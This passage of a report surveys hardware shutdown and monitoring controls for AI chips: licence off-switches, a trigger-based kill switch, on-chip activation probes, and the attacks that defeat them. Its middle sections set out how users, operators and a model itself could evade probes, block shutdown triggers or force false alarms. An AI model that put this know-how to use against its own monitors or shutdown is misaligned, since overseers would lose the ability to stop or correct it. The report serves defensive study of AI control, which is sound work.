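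Shorter licences would mean far more signatures. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day for every block, which comes to about 23,000 signatures a second. One-minute licences would require nearly 17 million a second, and a network fault of more than a minute would stop every chip.

An earlier design, suggested by Petrie (2024) in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, needs no new hardware because a firmware update would add licensing to existing chips. His example licence covers 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last an A100 about eight days. If a regulator stopped issuing licences, an owner with a stockpile could keep chips running much longer than that. He suggests issuing new licences only to owners who prove they have used their old ones.

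How long a licence would last on a throttled chip depends on what the off-switch counts. The embedded version counts operations, so a one-day licence would last five days on a chip running at a fifth of its full speed. The firmware version counts clock cycles, which the four memory throttles don't change, so a licence would still expire on time.

An on-chip classifier could avoid the wait by setting the allowance to zero as soon as it raised an alarm. Petrie suggests a similar response to attacks that disturb the chip's voltage, in which a detector inside the block would reset the counter. Nobody appears to have designed a version that responds to a model's behaviour.

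### A kill switch that waits for a command

A command can stop a chip much faster than an expired licence can. In the thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a circuit that disables or throttles a GPU when an outside monitor sends a trigger. The thesis was part of the Princeton work that led to the four throttles.

The trigger is a 64-byte message that travels as ordinary data. The circuit monitors what the GPU writes to memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the model. When a trigger passes, the circuit checks it with a secret key stored on the chip, using the standard encryption method ChaCha20-Poly1305. It also checks a counter, so an attacker can't record a trigger and send it again.

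Forzani built the circuit in RTL for two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted valid triggers and rejected repeated ones. Checking a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly 1 microsecond at the A100's clock speed. He estimates that the circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

The switch is a toggle, so presumably one valid trigger stops the chip and the next restarts it. An operator who received no confirmation might send a second trigger to be safe and accidentally turn the chip back on. Separate commands for stopping and restarting would avoid this problem.

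The trigger still has to reach the chip, and a model that recognised it might block it. Forzani therefore tried to hide the trigger in ordinary sentences. A language model turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. He chose sentences whose embeddings encoded the bytes of the trigger, so anyone trying to read it would have to run a full language model on the text.

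Forzani found two ways to detect the hidden trigger. A language model assigned low probability to the sentences that concealed it, and the program that decoded them used the GPU in a recognisably different way from normal inference. An adversary that knew what to look for might therefore find the trigger and block it. Forzani treats both problems as priorities for future work.

### From alarm to slowdown

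The table uses published figures to estimate how long each stage would take. It assumes that the model produces 50 tokens a second and that the chip runs at the A100's clock speed. No one has measured these stages together in a working system.

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A probe averages its score over 16 tokens | 320 milliseconds |
| A separate classifier checks the alarm | 50–90 milliseconds |
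| Automated investigators examine the activity and alert staff | Up to 30 minutes |
| Staff decide whether the alarm is false | Up to 30 minutes |
| The chip authenticates the trigger | 1 microsecond |
| The throttle changes level | 0.7 nanoseconds |
| The model settles at its new speed | 3.5–57 microseconds |

The two 30-minute stages come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI now runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token it produces. These pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and its available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and the 30-minute limit for staff starts when the alert is issued. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required for the models it covers.

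If people are involved, the response could take an hour, long enough for a model to produce 180,000 tokens. A fully automatic response would take about 0.4 seconds, or roughly 20 tokens. In both cases, detection and decision take almost all the time. The hardware stages together take less than 60 microseconds, about 0.015% of the automatic response time.

Authentication would take longer with public-key signatures like those in the off-switch, and an external trigger also has to cross a network, but both steps would normally take well under a second. A faster throttle would make no practical difference, while a probe that needed 8 tokens instead of 16 would save 160 milliseconds.

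According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were building automated shutdown. This would cut the response time from an hour to seconds or less, but the hardware would then act on detection mistakes without a person checking first.

The monitor may also miss an attack, in which case it would not trigger the throttle. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring by running it ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time.

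### Failing open and failing closed

Any of these controls could lose contact with its authoriser or with the data it needs. A control fails open if the chip then keeps running, and fails closed if the chip stops. Forzani's kill switch fails open because the chip runs until a trigger arrives, whereas Petrie's off-switch fails closed because the chip runs only while it has permission.

| Problem | If the control fails open | If the control fails closed |
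|---|---|---|
| The network goes down | Work continues, but nobody can stop it remotely | Work stops when the permission runs out |
| An adversary blocks the messages | The adversary keeps the chip running | The adversary shuts the chip down |
| The authoriser loses its keys | The stop command no longer works | The chip becomes permanently unusable |
| The classifier can't read a new model | The model runs without monitoring | The model can't run |

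Failing closed, where a chip stops if it can't renew its licence, is much safer against a model that tries to avoid shutdown, because cutting the connection would stop the model too. But it also gives anyone who wants to disrupt a data centre an easy way to do it. Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a connection, and delivering licences by satellite or on a physical storage device in an emergency. Both measures make accidental shutdowns less likely, but longer licences also delay deliberate ones.

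Hardware faults are another risk. Suppose a chip has 10,000 security blocks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a defect that makes it stop for no reason. The chance that a chip has at least one such block is:

1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If every block were essential, one chip in a hundred would fail. Manufacturers already handle such defects with testing and spare circuits, but spare circuits would need care because an attacker might use them to bypass a block.

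Petrie leaves open who should be able to withhold licences, but mentions national regulators or a group of countries. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the American congressman wants Congress to create shutdown powers over frontier AI before its current session ends.

A chip that lost contact could slow down instead of stopping, a compromise that Ma and Forzani do not propose. Urgent work could continue at a fifth of its speed while engineers repaired the connection, and an agent that cut the connection on purpose would gain little. If contact had not resumed after a set time, the chip could then stop completely. The time limit would depend on the work, so an operator might allow a day for a hospital's diagnostic model but only a few minutes for an agent whose hacking skills it was testing.

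## Evading the classifier

A classifier built into a chip can be wrong even if no software can alter it or switch it off. If an attacker influences the activations the classifier reads so that a harmful task gets a low score, the throttle does not engage.

Engineers have already run into this problem with hardware malware detectors, which look for malicious programs in low-level signals such as the mix of instructions a processor runs. In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) trained a detector that caught about 92% of malware, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Then, acting as an attacker who could see the detector's decisions but not its design, they used those decisions to train a copy that agreed with the original more than 99% of the time. They used the copy to produce modified malware that still worked, and the original detector caught only about 24% of this modified malware.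 The experiment used recorded instructions, not a finished chip, but the same detector built into a chip would have made the same mistakes.

### Four kinds of adversary

Whether an adversary can keep the score low depends on what they control.

| Adversary | What they control | Why the score might stay low | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Only the input | The request is unlike the harmful examples in the probe's training data | The training examples cover the attacks people will try |
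| Operator | The software that runs the model | The circuit reads incomplete or wrongly labelled data | The software correctly declares what the data is |
| Someone who can retrain the model | The model's weights | The model represents the harmful behaviour differently | The model is the one the probe was trained on |
| The model itself | What it writes, and how it responds to training | The harmful behaviour produces little of the monitored signal | The signal does not change because someone is monitoring it |

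A user needs no special access to evade the classifier. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) cites research in which optimised inputs reliably hid unsafe activity from probes.

Evasion by the operator matters most when the monitor is meant to enforce rules on the chip's owner. A dishonest operator could mislabel the data the monitor reads, or split a harmful task so that no single request looks suspicious.

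Duan's fine-tuning tests showed that retraining a model can weaken a probe even when nobody intends it to. Someone who retrained a model specifically to evade the probe could presumably weaken it further.

Blandfort and Graham also cite evidence that models can learn, through further training, to evade some monitors of their internal states. A developer could cause this by accident if they penalise a model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, because the model may learn to avoid the alarm while keeping the behaviour that triggered it. A model already in use normally cannot change its weights, so to evade the monitor it would have to influence its activations through what it reads and writes.

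An AI agent can occupy several of these positions. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged messages, so each could supply input to the others as a user does. Their administrator access could also have given them an operator's control over the inference software.

### Adversarial tests of the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on two sets of attacks held out of the training data. One set applied published jailbreaks to harmful requests, producing about 17,000 prompts. The other contained 431 harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise them. Because rewriting can make a request harmless, a language model checked that the response to each rewritten request was at least as harmful as the response that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original.

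| Classifier | Missed published jailbreaks | Missed disguised requests | False alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 70.5% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 3.3% | 35.5% | 4.9% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
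| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.7% | 20.7% | 19.7% |

The windowed attention probe, which the group selected for further experiments, missed few of the published jailbreaks but more than 40% of the disguised requests. The moving-average probe missed far fewer disguised requests, but it raised alarms too readily and would be unusable on ordinary conversations about security.

Retraining on one kind of attack did little to help catch the others. The attention probe trained on long prompts caught nearly all the long attacks, but it still missed more than a third of the disguised requests, and it missed slightly more of the published jailbreaks than the original version did. The group reports no retraining on jailbreaks or disguised requests, so how much that would help is unknown.

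A persistent attacker would probably do better than these figures suggest, because each disguised request was a single attempt. The group used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for the attacking model. This raised the share of attempts that both evaded the monitor and got a harmful answer from 20% to 26%. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability:

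1 − 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 95%

The real figure would be lower, because some requests are harder to disguise than others. But Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers, who know about a defence and design their attacks to defeat it.

### Attackers who learn from feedback

The Gemini group also tried giving the attacking model up to ten turns per request, telling it after each turn whether it had evaded the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This worked no better than repeating the first turn from scratch.

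Feedback made a large difference in Blandfort and Graham's experiment. Their probe for detecting high-stakes conversations had an AUROC of 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5 generated conversations meant to be misclassified, and received feedback after each batch on which ones had worked. The probe missed 8% of the high-stakes conversations in the first batch and 64% in the second half of the experiment. When the goal was to cause false alarms instead, GPT-5's success rate rose from 20% to 88%. Weaker attackers succeeded less often, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B never got far above 7%.

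The two results may differ because the attackers had different tasks. Google's attacker had to get past the model's safety training as well as the monitor, and it started again with each request. GPT-5 only had to produce examples that the probe misclassified, and could reuse anything that worked.

Blandfort and Graham's percentages come from invented examples, so they do not estimate how often a real attack would succeed. The reference labels for which conversations were high-stakes came from a GPT-5 model, and the researchers disagreed with some of them. Still, an attacker using only ordinary prompts, with no access to the model's internals, found weaknesses that were not apparent from the good average score.

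A throttle could supply this kind of feedback. A software monitor can record an alarm without the user noticing, but a fivefold slowdown is obvious. The operator could delay the slowdown by a random amount to make it less informative, though the harmful task would continue in the meantime.

### Secret and random monitors

Keeping part of the monitor secret can make it harder to evade. Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. An ordinary probe fails this standard because anyone with the model and similar training data can build one much like it.

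Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, designed a monitor with such a key. They choose a secret random direction w, then fine-tune the model so that its activations h point towards w when it gives a harmful response and away from w otherwise. The detector measures how closely the two align:

cosine similarity = (h·w) ÷ (|h| × |w|)

An attacker can build a practice detector with a different key, but it gives little information about the real one, because two random vectors of 8,192 values typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.01.

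The group tested this monitor on Qwen2.5-7B with the thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. The ordinary attack used an automated search for prompts that produced harmful responses. The adaptive attack also rewarded prompts for evading a practice detector.

| Monitor | Harmful responses missed, ordinary attack | Harmful responses missed, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, a text classifier | 90% | 85% |
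| Qwen3Guard, a text classifier | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation probe with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

Practice helped against the ordinary probe because an independently trained copy relied on much the same pattern. Against the keyed probe, practice on the wrong key made the attack less effective. Aremu and colleagues emphasise the drop to 37%, but a sensible attacker would use whichever attack worked better. Under the more effective attack on each probe, the keyed probe missed 68% of harmful responses and the other three missed 88–93%, so its advantage is real but smaller than the 37% figure suggests.

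The attackers in this test could not query the real detector, so the results do not cover an attacker who can tell when an alarm has gone off. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores slightly, by 2.2 percentage points on a coding benchmark.

Hardware could help by storing the key where the model and its software cannot read it. But the key has to match the fine-tuned model, so every chip running that model would need the same one. If millions of chips carry one key, extracting it from a single chip exposes them all. Giving each chip its own key would require fine-tuning a separate model for each. A secret threshold is easier to vary between chips, but it is only one number, and an attacker who can observe alarms could gradually estimate it.

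Hiding which signals the monitor uses offers limited protection too. *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calculates that a detector using 8 of a processor's 20 performance counters could use any of 125,970 combinations. This is equivalent to a key of less than 17 bits, which a computer could search quickly. An attacker who trains a copy of the detector on its decisions may not need to guess the combination. The paper therefore recommends using several classifiers and changing the counters they read.

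*On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) describes a similar defence, in which the system switches at random between different detectors. Islam and colleagues propose using the hardware itself to add randomness, by lowering the detector's voltage without slowing its clock. This causes occasional random errors in the detector's arithmetic, so borderline decisions vary and the detector is harder to copy. Chips are well suited to randomised defences because they can generate random choices that software cannot predict.

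Randomness helps most against long tasks. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of evading each of 50 independent random checks. Its chance of evading them all is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

An attacker who needs only one harmful answer, and has a 10% chance of evading a random check on each attempt, would probably succeed at least once in 20 attempts. Kramár and colleagues avoid randomised decisions for this reason. Random checks therefore work better when an early alarm stops further attempts.

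### Adding other checks

Several probes at different layers would force an attacker to keep all their scores low at once. If each missed 30% of attacks independently, three probes would together miss 2.7%. But probes trained on the same examples may rely on similar patterns and miss the same attacks, as the ordinary probes in the practice experiment tended to do. Extra probes can also raise the false-alarm rate. Guaranteeing a combined rate of at most 1% would mean limiting each of three probes to about 0.33%. Running the extra probes in hardware would add little overhead.

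The choice of layer also matters. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that, for a Mistral model, the layer with the best AUROC on the training data did not work best on new data.

Attestation is the main defence against someone who retrains the model, if the chip refuses to run unapproved weights. But it only confirms which model is running, so a model that had learned to evade the probe before its developer submitted it would still pass. Attestation also doesn't protect against inputs written to evade the probe.

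To reduce that risk, developers can avoid training a model against the monitor they will later use on it. They can also avoid indirect pressure, such as testing many versions and releasing the one that sets off the fewest alarms. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* explores whether some training of this kind can be safe. A cautious developer could still keep one set of probes for development and another only for deployment. Hardware cannot enforce this separation, because the training happens before the model reaches the chip, but sealed storage could make the deployment probes harder to use by mistake during development.

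Checking the model's outputs gives the monitor another chance to catch an attack that evades the probe. The Gemini tests made a related comparison, though between two classifiers that both read inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many disguised requests as the windowed attention probe, but more than three times as many published jailbreaks. Flagging a request when either classifier does would therefore miss at most 20.7% of the disguised requests and 2.4% of the jailbreaks, but would raise more false alarms.

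Google's cheaper arrangement consults Flash only when the probe is uncertain, so an attack that gets a confidently low score from the probe never reaches Flash. Sending Flash a random sample of low-scoring requests would catch some of these attacks and show the operator that the probe was failing. The chip could select the sample and keep an accurate copy of the output, but judging the output would still require another model.

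### When someone finds a bypass

Even extensive testing is unlikely to find every weakness. Before releasing its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic and outside groups spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Three days after the release, according to Aremu and colleagues, the US government suspended access after a report of a possible bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the bypass was serious, saying that it was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results. But the company thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible at present, and it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

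Anthropic tries to make jailbreaks narrow or resource-intensive, monitor for successful ones and block them quickly. It keeps customer data for 30 days, partly to study and respond to attacks. This strategy requires defences that Anthropic can change.

If the classifier is fixed in hardware, a published bypass could work on every chip with the same circuit until the owners replace the chips. An updatable table of probe weights would allow a faster repair, but it would not help if the circuit reads the wrong signals. Operators could also add a software check for the known attack, but the system would then depend partly on software that a capable agent might disable.

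### What a credible test would include

A test should assume that attackers know the design and can practise on a copy. BARE-AI's adaptive tests partly met this standard, but they covered only attackers who damage the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds no standardised, independent test of this kind even for software that checks an agent's actions, and no agreement on what abilities to assume the attacker has.

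Testers should also fix the false-alarm limit and the threshold before the attacks begin. In Aremu and colleagues' tests, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.97 on one family of jailbreaks but missed 33% of the harmful responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. In one test on a Llama model, the probe from *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* stopped every attack, but also every harmless response used for comparison.

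Results should be reported separately for each kind of attack and model, because a single average would hide the differences between them. The same Llama probe stopped all the attacks in two other adaptive categories, but only 65% of those chosen specifically to lower its score. A probe for a Mistral model stopped none of the attacks in these three categories.

A test of an on-chip monitor could give each adversary the following access:

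| Adversary | Access during the test | What counts as evasion |
|---|---|---|
| User | The design, a practice monitor, and a stated number of attempts and amount of feedback | A harmful response with no alarm |
| Operator | Control of the inference software | A harmful task that runs without an alarm |
| Someone who can retrain the model | The weights and a practice monitor | A modified model that the chip accepts and that causes harm without an alarm |
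| The model itself | Information about the monitor, and training that rewards evading a practice version | Harmful behaviour that continues after the alarms stop |

When every attempt to evade the classifier fails, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. If 299 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. That confidence does not extend to a new kind of attack or to an attacker who improves with practice.

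The model itself is the hardest adversary to represent, because a monitor that catches staged misbehaviour may still miss the real thing.

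## Attacks on the monitor, the trigger and the keys

An attacker who can't fool the classifier may be able to attack the hardware around it. An automatic shutdown works only if the factory built the intended circuit, the firmware configures it correctly, the memory holds the correct values, the trigger reaches the throttle, and the right people hold the signing keys.

| Link | What an attacker would need | Main protection | What the protection assumes |
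|---|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | Influence over the design house, the factory or their software | Published designs, and scans of sample chips | Scans are detailed enough to reveal a small change |
| Firmware | A valid signature, or a flaw in the signature check | Signed firmware and version checks | The checking circuit works and the signers are honest |
| On-chip memory | A way to alter values that ordinary software can't address | Separate memory, spare copies and error correction | The firmware is sound and nobody probes the chip |
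| Trigger channel | Control of something on the trigger's path | Signatures and message counters | The path stays open, or the chip stops when it closes |
| Signing keys | Copies of enough keys to approve a command | Several independent key holders | One attacker can't rob or pressure them all |
| Physical access | The chip, laboratory equipment and time | Sealed enclosures and inspections | Tampering is too expensive, or leaves traces that somebody looks for |

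### Design and manufacture

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip during design or manufacture. A Trojan in the monitor could, for example, suppress alarms whenever a secret pattern appears in the input. *BARE-AI* acknowledges that a Trojan could bypass any monitor on the chip, including its own.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the Trojan. If it waits for one particular 64-bit pattern, a tester trying a billion patterns a second could need up to 585 years to find it. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) designed a Trojan for custom edge chips that reads a few chosen neurons and adds as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power. Attackers, like defenders, can therefore read activations in hardware with little extra area or power, which makes supply-chain security important.

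Ansari considers governments a more serious threat when they compromise the supply chain than when they physically attack finished chips, because one change can spread through a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne point out that a country subject to monitoring might also help design the hardware. It could deliberately introduce a weakness, such as an enclosure that fails to stop one type of laser attack.

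A Trojan might be easier to find in a monitor built into the main chip than in one attached later as a separate part. A factory normally prints every chip of a design from the same set of masks, so the Trojan would be in all of them, and a sufficiently detailed scan of one chip could reveal it. If the monitors are separate parts, an attacker could replace just a few with fakes. With 10 fakes among 100,000 monitors, inspectors would have to scan about 26,000 at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one fake.

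Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the monitor's logic on a reprogrammable chip. Its regular structure may be easier to inspect, and engineers can load different arrangements of the same logic, so the designer of a hardware Trojan can't be sure which part to attack. They also propose fitting processors from several manufacturers, but warn that a single compromised one might be able to sabotage the chip's work.

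### Firmware updates

A monitor that ordinary software can't reach may still get its settings from firmware. In BARE-AI's design, only trusted firmware can change the monitor's configuration. An attacker who controlled that firmware could switch off counters or change thresholds without altering the circuit. The team says that its system would then be only as secure as the rest of the chip.

The usual defence is secure boot, in which the chip checks the manufacturer's signature before it runs any firmware. Rollback protection adds a version check, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. If the chip has recorded version 7 as its minimum, it will reject version 5.

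Physically disturbing a chip can sometimes make it accept firmware with no valid signature. Designers can make this harder by repeating the signature check and comparing the results. Secure boot also depends on the signers, since it will accept a harmful update from anyone with the right key.

Updates also take time to reach every chip. If a chip must accept an update only once every three months, an operator could leave a known flaw open for that long after a fix is available. Petrie and Aarne discuss giving owners a permanent minimum service, under which the chip would always run at least at a reduced speed, regardless of later rules. This would limit the power of the people who sign updates, but nobody could fix a flaw in the minimum service without the owner's cooperation.

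### Memory inside the chip

The BARE-AI team argues that the bit-flip attacks its detector looks for can't disable the detector by altering its settings, because those settings are stored in a different kind of memory from the model's weights.

A Rowhammer attack repeatedly accesses one row of cells in DRAM, the memory that holds the weights, to disturb the bits in neighbouring rows. BARE-AI's counters and classifier settings take up only a few kilobytes, so they fit in on-chip registers and SRAM. Rowhammer doesn't affect these cells, and the attacker's software has no addresses for them.

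The monitor's small size also makes extra protection cheap. The team proposes using three copies of its 0.043-square-millimetre classifier and taking the majority result:

2 extra copies × 0.043 mm² = 0.086 mm²

This is less than 4% of the smallest accelerator the team considered. A standard error-correcting code would add 12.5% to the stored data, which is 512 bytes for a 4-kilobyte monitor and 17.5 GB for the 140 GB of weights in Llama-3-70B. The chip could also regularly compare a hash of the monitor's settings with a permanent reference copy.

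This is a convincing argument that Rowhammer would fail, but the team bases it on how the memories work and hasn't attacked a finished chip. The argument should also apply to a linear probe, which is small enough to fit on the chip, but probably not to a full sparse autoencoder. Even a well-protected probe could give a wrong answer if an attacker altered the activations in main memory before the probe read them.

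Three copies protect against a fault in one of them, but not against a malicious update that changes all three. BARE-AI also excludes attackers who compromise the trusted firmware, insert a Trojan or use microprobing, which means reading or changing signals through direct contact with the circuit.

### The path of the trigger

An alarm that stays on the chip needs only a protected connection between the classifier and the throttle. An external trigger passes through more points where an attacker could interfere, and signatures and message counters don't stop them from blocking the signal.

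When a model is split across chips and a probe has to combine subtotals from several monitors, one compromised monitor could prevent an alarm. Suppose the subtotals from eight chips add up to 5, and the alarm threshold is 0. If one monitor reports a number 6 lower than the true one, the total falls to −1 and the alarm is not triggered. A signature would prove which monitor sent the number, but not that the number was correct.

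In the encryption scheme that Petrie and Aarne outline for links between accelerators, each sender shares a single session key with all its approved recipients for speed, so an attacker who compromises one recipient could read the sender's messages or send false ones in its name. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a record of what they have sent with a private key that they never share. A separate monitor also relies on the connection through which it reads the accelerator's memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

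### Signing keys

An attacker with a stolen key could send valid shutdown commands, approve a harmful update or restart a chip that the operator had stopped. A public-key system limits the damage from attacks on individual chips, because the chips hold no signing key. Forzani's kill switch instead uses a secret key stored on the chip, so if many chips shared one key, an attacker who extracted it from one could command the others.

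Several key holders are harder to rob than one, but requiring too many signatures makes the system fragile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a thief copies any given key and a 5% chance that its holder loses it, with all these events independent:

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the holders can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
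| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five keys is safer than relying on one in both respects. The advantage shrinks if the holders answer to the same government or use the same software, which a single attack could compromise.

Collecting signatures also takes time, which is a drawback in an emergency. One solution would be to let a single party slow a chip but require three to stop it or change its classifier. An on-chip classifier could act without any signature, but someone would still have to approve its updates.

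The signature check may also become less secure over time. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe, the only remedy may be to replace the hardware. Petrie and Aarne would therefore prefer signatures that can resist future quantum computers.

### Physical access

A secure enclosure seals the chip or a group of chips against tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible or measurable traces when someone opens it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion, for example through a change in a conducting mesh in its walls, and then erases secret keys or permanently disables the chip.

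Petrie and Aarne say evidence of tampering is enough to check what an owner has already done. To guarantee that an owner obeys a rule in future, the enclosure must disable the chip before the owner can remove the monitor. An automatic shutdown needs this stronger protection, at least if it is meant to work against the owner. A company that only wants to control its own model could rely more on locks, guards and cameras.

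The best commercial enclosures protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne conclude that governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat and allow for repairs. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,000 GPUs, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Opening a sealed rack for every repair would give attackers regular chances to tamper with it. Sealing each chip separately would take more engineering.

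Ansari argues that a monitor doesn't need to be tamper-proof to be useful. The appropriate standard depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Standard Ansari considers sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding costs or reporting rules | Weak firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-funded groups outside government | Electrical disturbance, and measurements that leak keys | Cheating costs more than complying |
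| Governments | Circuit editing, reverse engineering and supply-chain compromise | Tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find |

Ansari compares the last standard to nuclear inspections. Editing thousands of chips one by one would be uneconomic even for a government, and inspectors might notice. But discovering the edits months later would not stop a harmful task that took an hour, so this standard suits treaty enforcement better than stopping an AI agent.

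An AI agent doesn't fully fit any of the three groups. It can't open an enclosure without a human accomplice, but it can search for flaws in firmware. The agents in the Hugging Face incident acted through software, so the software parts of the chain deserve at least as much attention as the enclosure.

### How ready these protections are

Companies already sell chips with signed firmware and some forms of attestation. However, Ansari notes that the security features on Nvidia's H100 were built for customers sharing a cloud service, and do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. Hardware off-switches and attestation that could withstand attack by a government still require research and development. Ansari rates a scheme requiring multi-party approval of training runs as speculative.

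Ansari also thinks the estimate of 40,000 transistors for each of Petrie's proposed security blocks may be too low. It appears to leave out the extra space needed to protect against leaking keys and electrical disturbance.

Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic about modest protection. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that the result could be in use within one to three years. Securing hardware against a government that openly attacks it is much harder.

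### Forced false alarms

An automatic shutdown gives attackers a new way to disrupt a service. Blandfort and Graham showed in an experiment that an attacker can learn to write harmless conversations that usually set off a probe. If each alarm stopped a chip for a 30-minute review, 48 well-timed requests could keep it idle all day and halt the work of everyone sharing it.

The attacker may not need an account with the service. An agent that reads web pages or emails could encounter text written to set off its monitor, and the operator would then slow or stop an innocent user's task.

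An attacker could also force false alarms to make real attacks easier to miss. The earlier example of a million daily tasks produced about 1,000 false alarms and 8 correct ones. Adding 9,000 false alarms would reduce the share of correct alarms from 0.8% to 0.08%. An operator might then raise the threshold or start ignoring alarms.

If the response affected only the suspect request, most attackers would disrupt only their own work, which would remove much of the incentive to attack. Operators could also restrict accounts that repeatedly cause alarms and require a second classifier to agree before stopping a chip. A rule that disables the monitor when alarms become too frequent would be risky, since an attacker could trigger enough alarms to switch it off.

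Tamper sensors carry a similar risk, and if a sensor permanently disables a chip, a false alarm destroys expensive equipment. An operator with 100,000 sealed chips, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per year, would lose about 10 chips a year. A saboteur who could set off the sensors might destroy many more.

### Misuse by the people in control

Whoever controls the trigger could stop a competitor's service, punish a critic or cut off another country. Ansari regards this as mainly a political problem. Most advanced chips come from a few companies and countries, so the ability to shut chips down remotely would give those countries power over everyone who buys from them. Ansari expects many governments to reject even a well-engineered design if it gives one country this power.

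The monitor's readings can also be misused. Activations are computed from users' text and can reveal what it is about, so a company or government with access to them could search them for trade secrets, political opinions or private information.

Changing what the monitor detects might need no new hardware. A linear probe that detects malware requests and one that detects criticism of a government could run on the same circuit with different weights. Publishing the weights would let outsiders test what the probe detects, but it would also help attackers practise evading it. As a compromise, several independent auditors could test a secret set of weights before any of them signs it.

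### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against built-in shutdown controls in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. In his view, a kill switch is a permanent flaw beyond the user's control and a single point of failure that hackers and hostile groups would exploit. He added that it would damage trust in American technology.

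Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He rejected comparisons with remotely erasing a lost phone, because that feature is optional software under the owner's control.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign buyers trust, but the security argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives. A secret switch controlled by one party would have the weaknesses that Reber describes.

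Supporters of hardware controls can reply that a switch need not be secret or have a single controller. Ansari describes proposals that would require approval from all or most of a group of governments before certain actions. This protects against one stolen key or one government acting alone. But a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures could let an attacker bypass all the signers at once, and in a fixed circuit the flaw might be impossible to repair.

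Another reply is that the readings can stay on the chip. BARE-AI is designed to send out only its verdict and, optionally, the number of the layer that caused the alarm. This would keep users' text and activations away from whoever receives the alarms. But a verdict can still reveal something sensitive if someone has changed what the classifier detects. It also gives the operator little help in deciding whether an alarm is false.

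An on-chip classifier that slows the owner's model under rules the owner chose would avoid much of Reber's objection, because no outside party could command it. His objection is stronger against a system that lets a government stop a chip against its owner's wishes.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require security mechanisms on AI chips to prevent smuggling, especially to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

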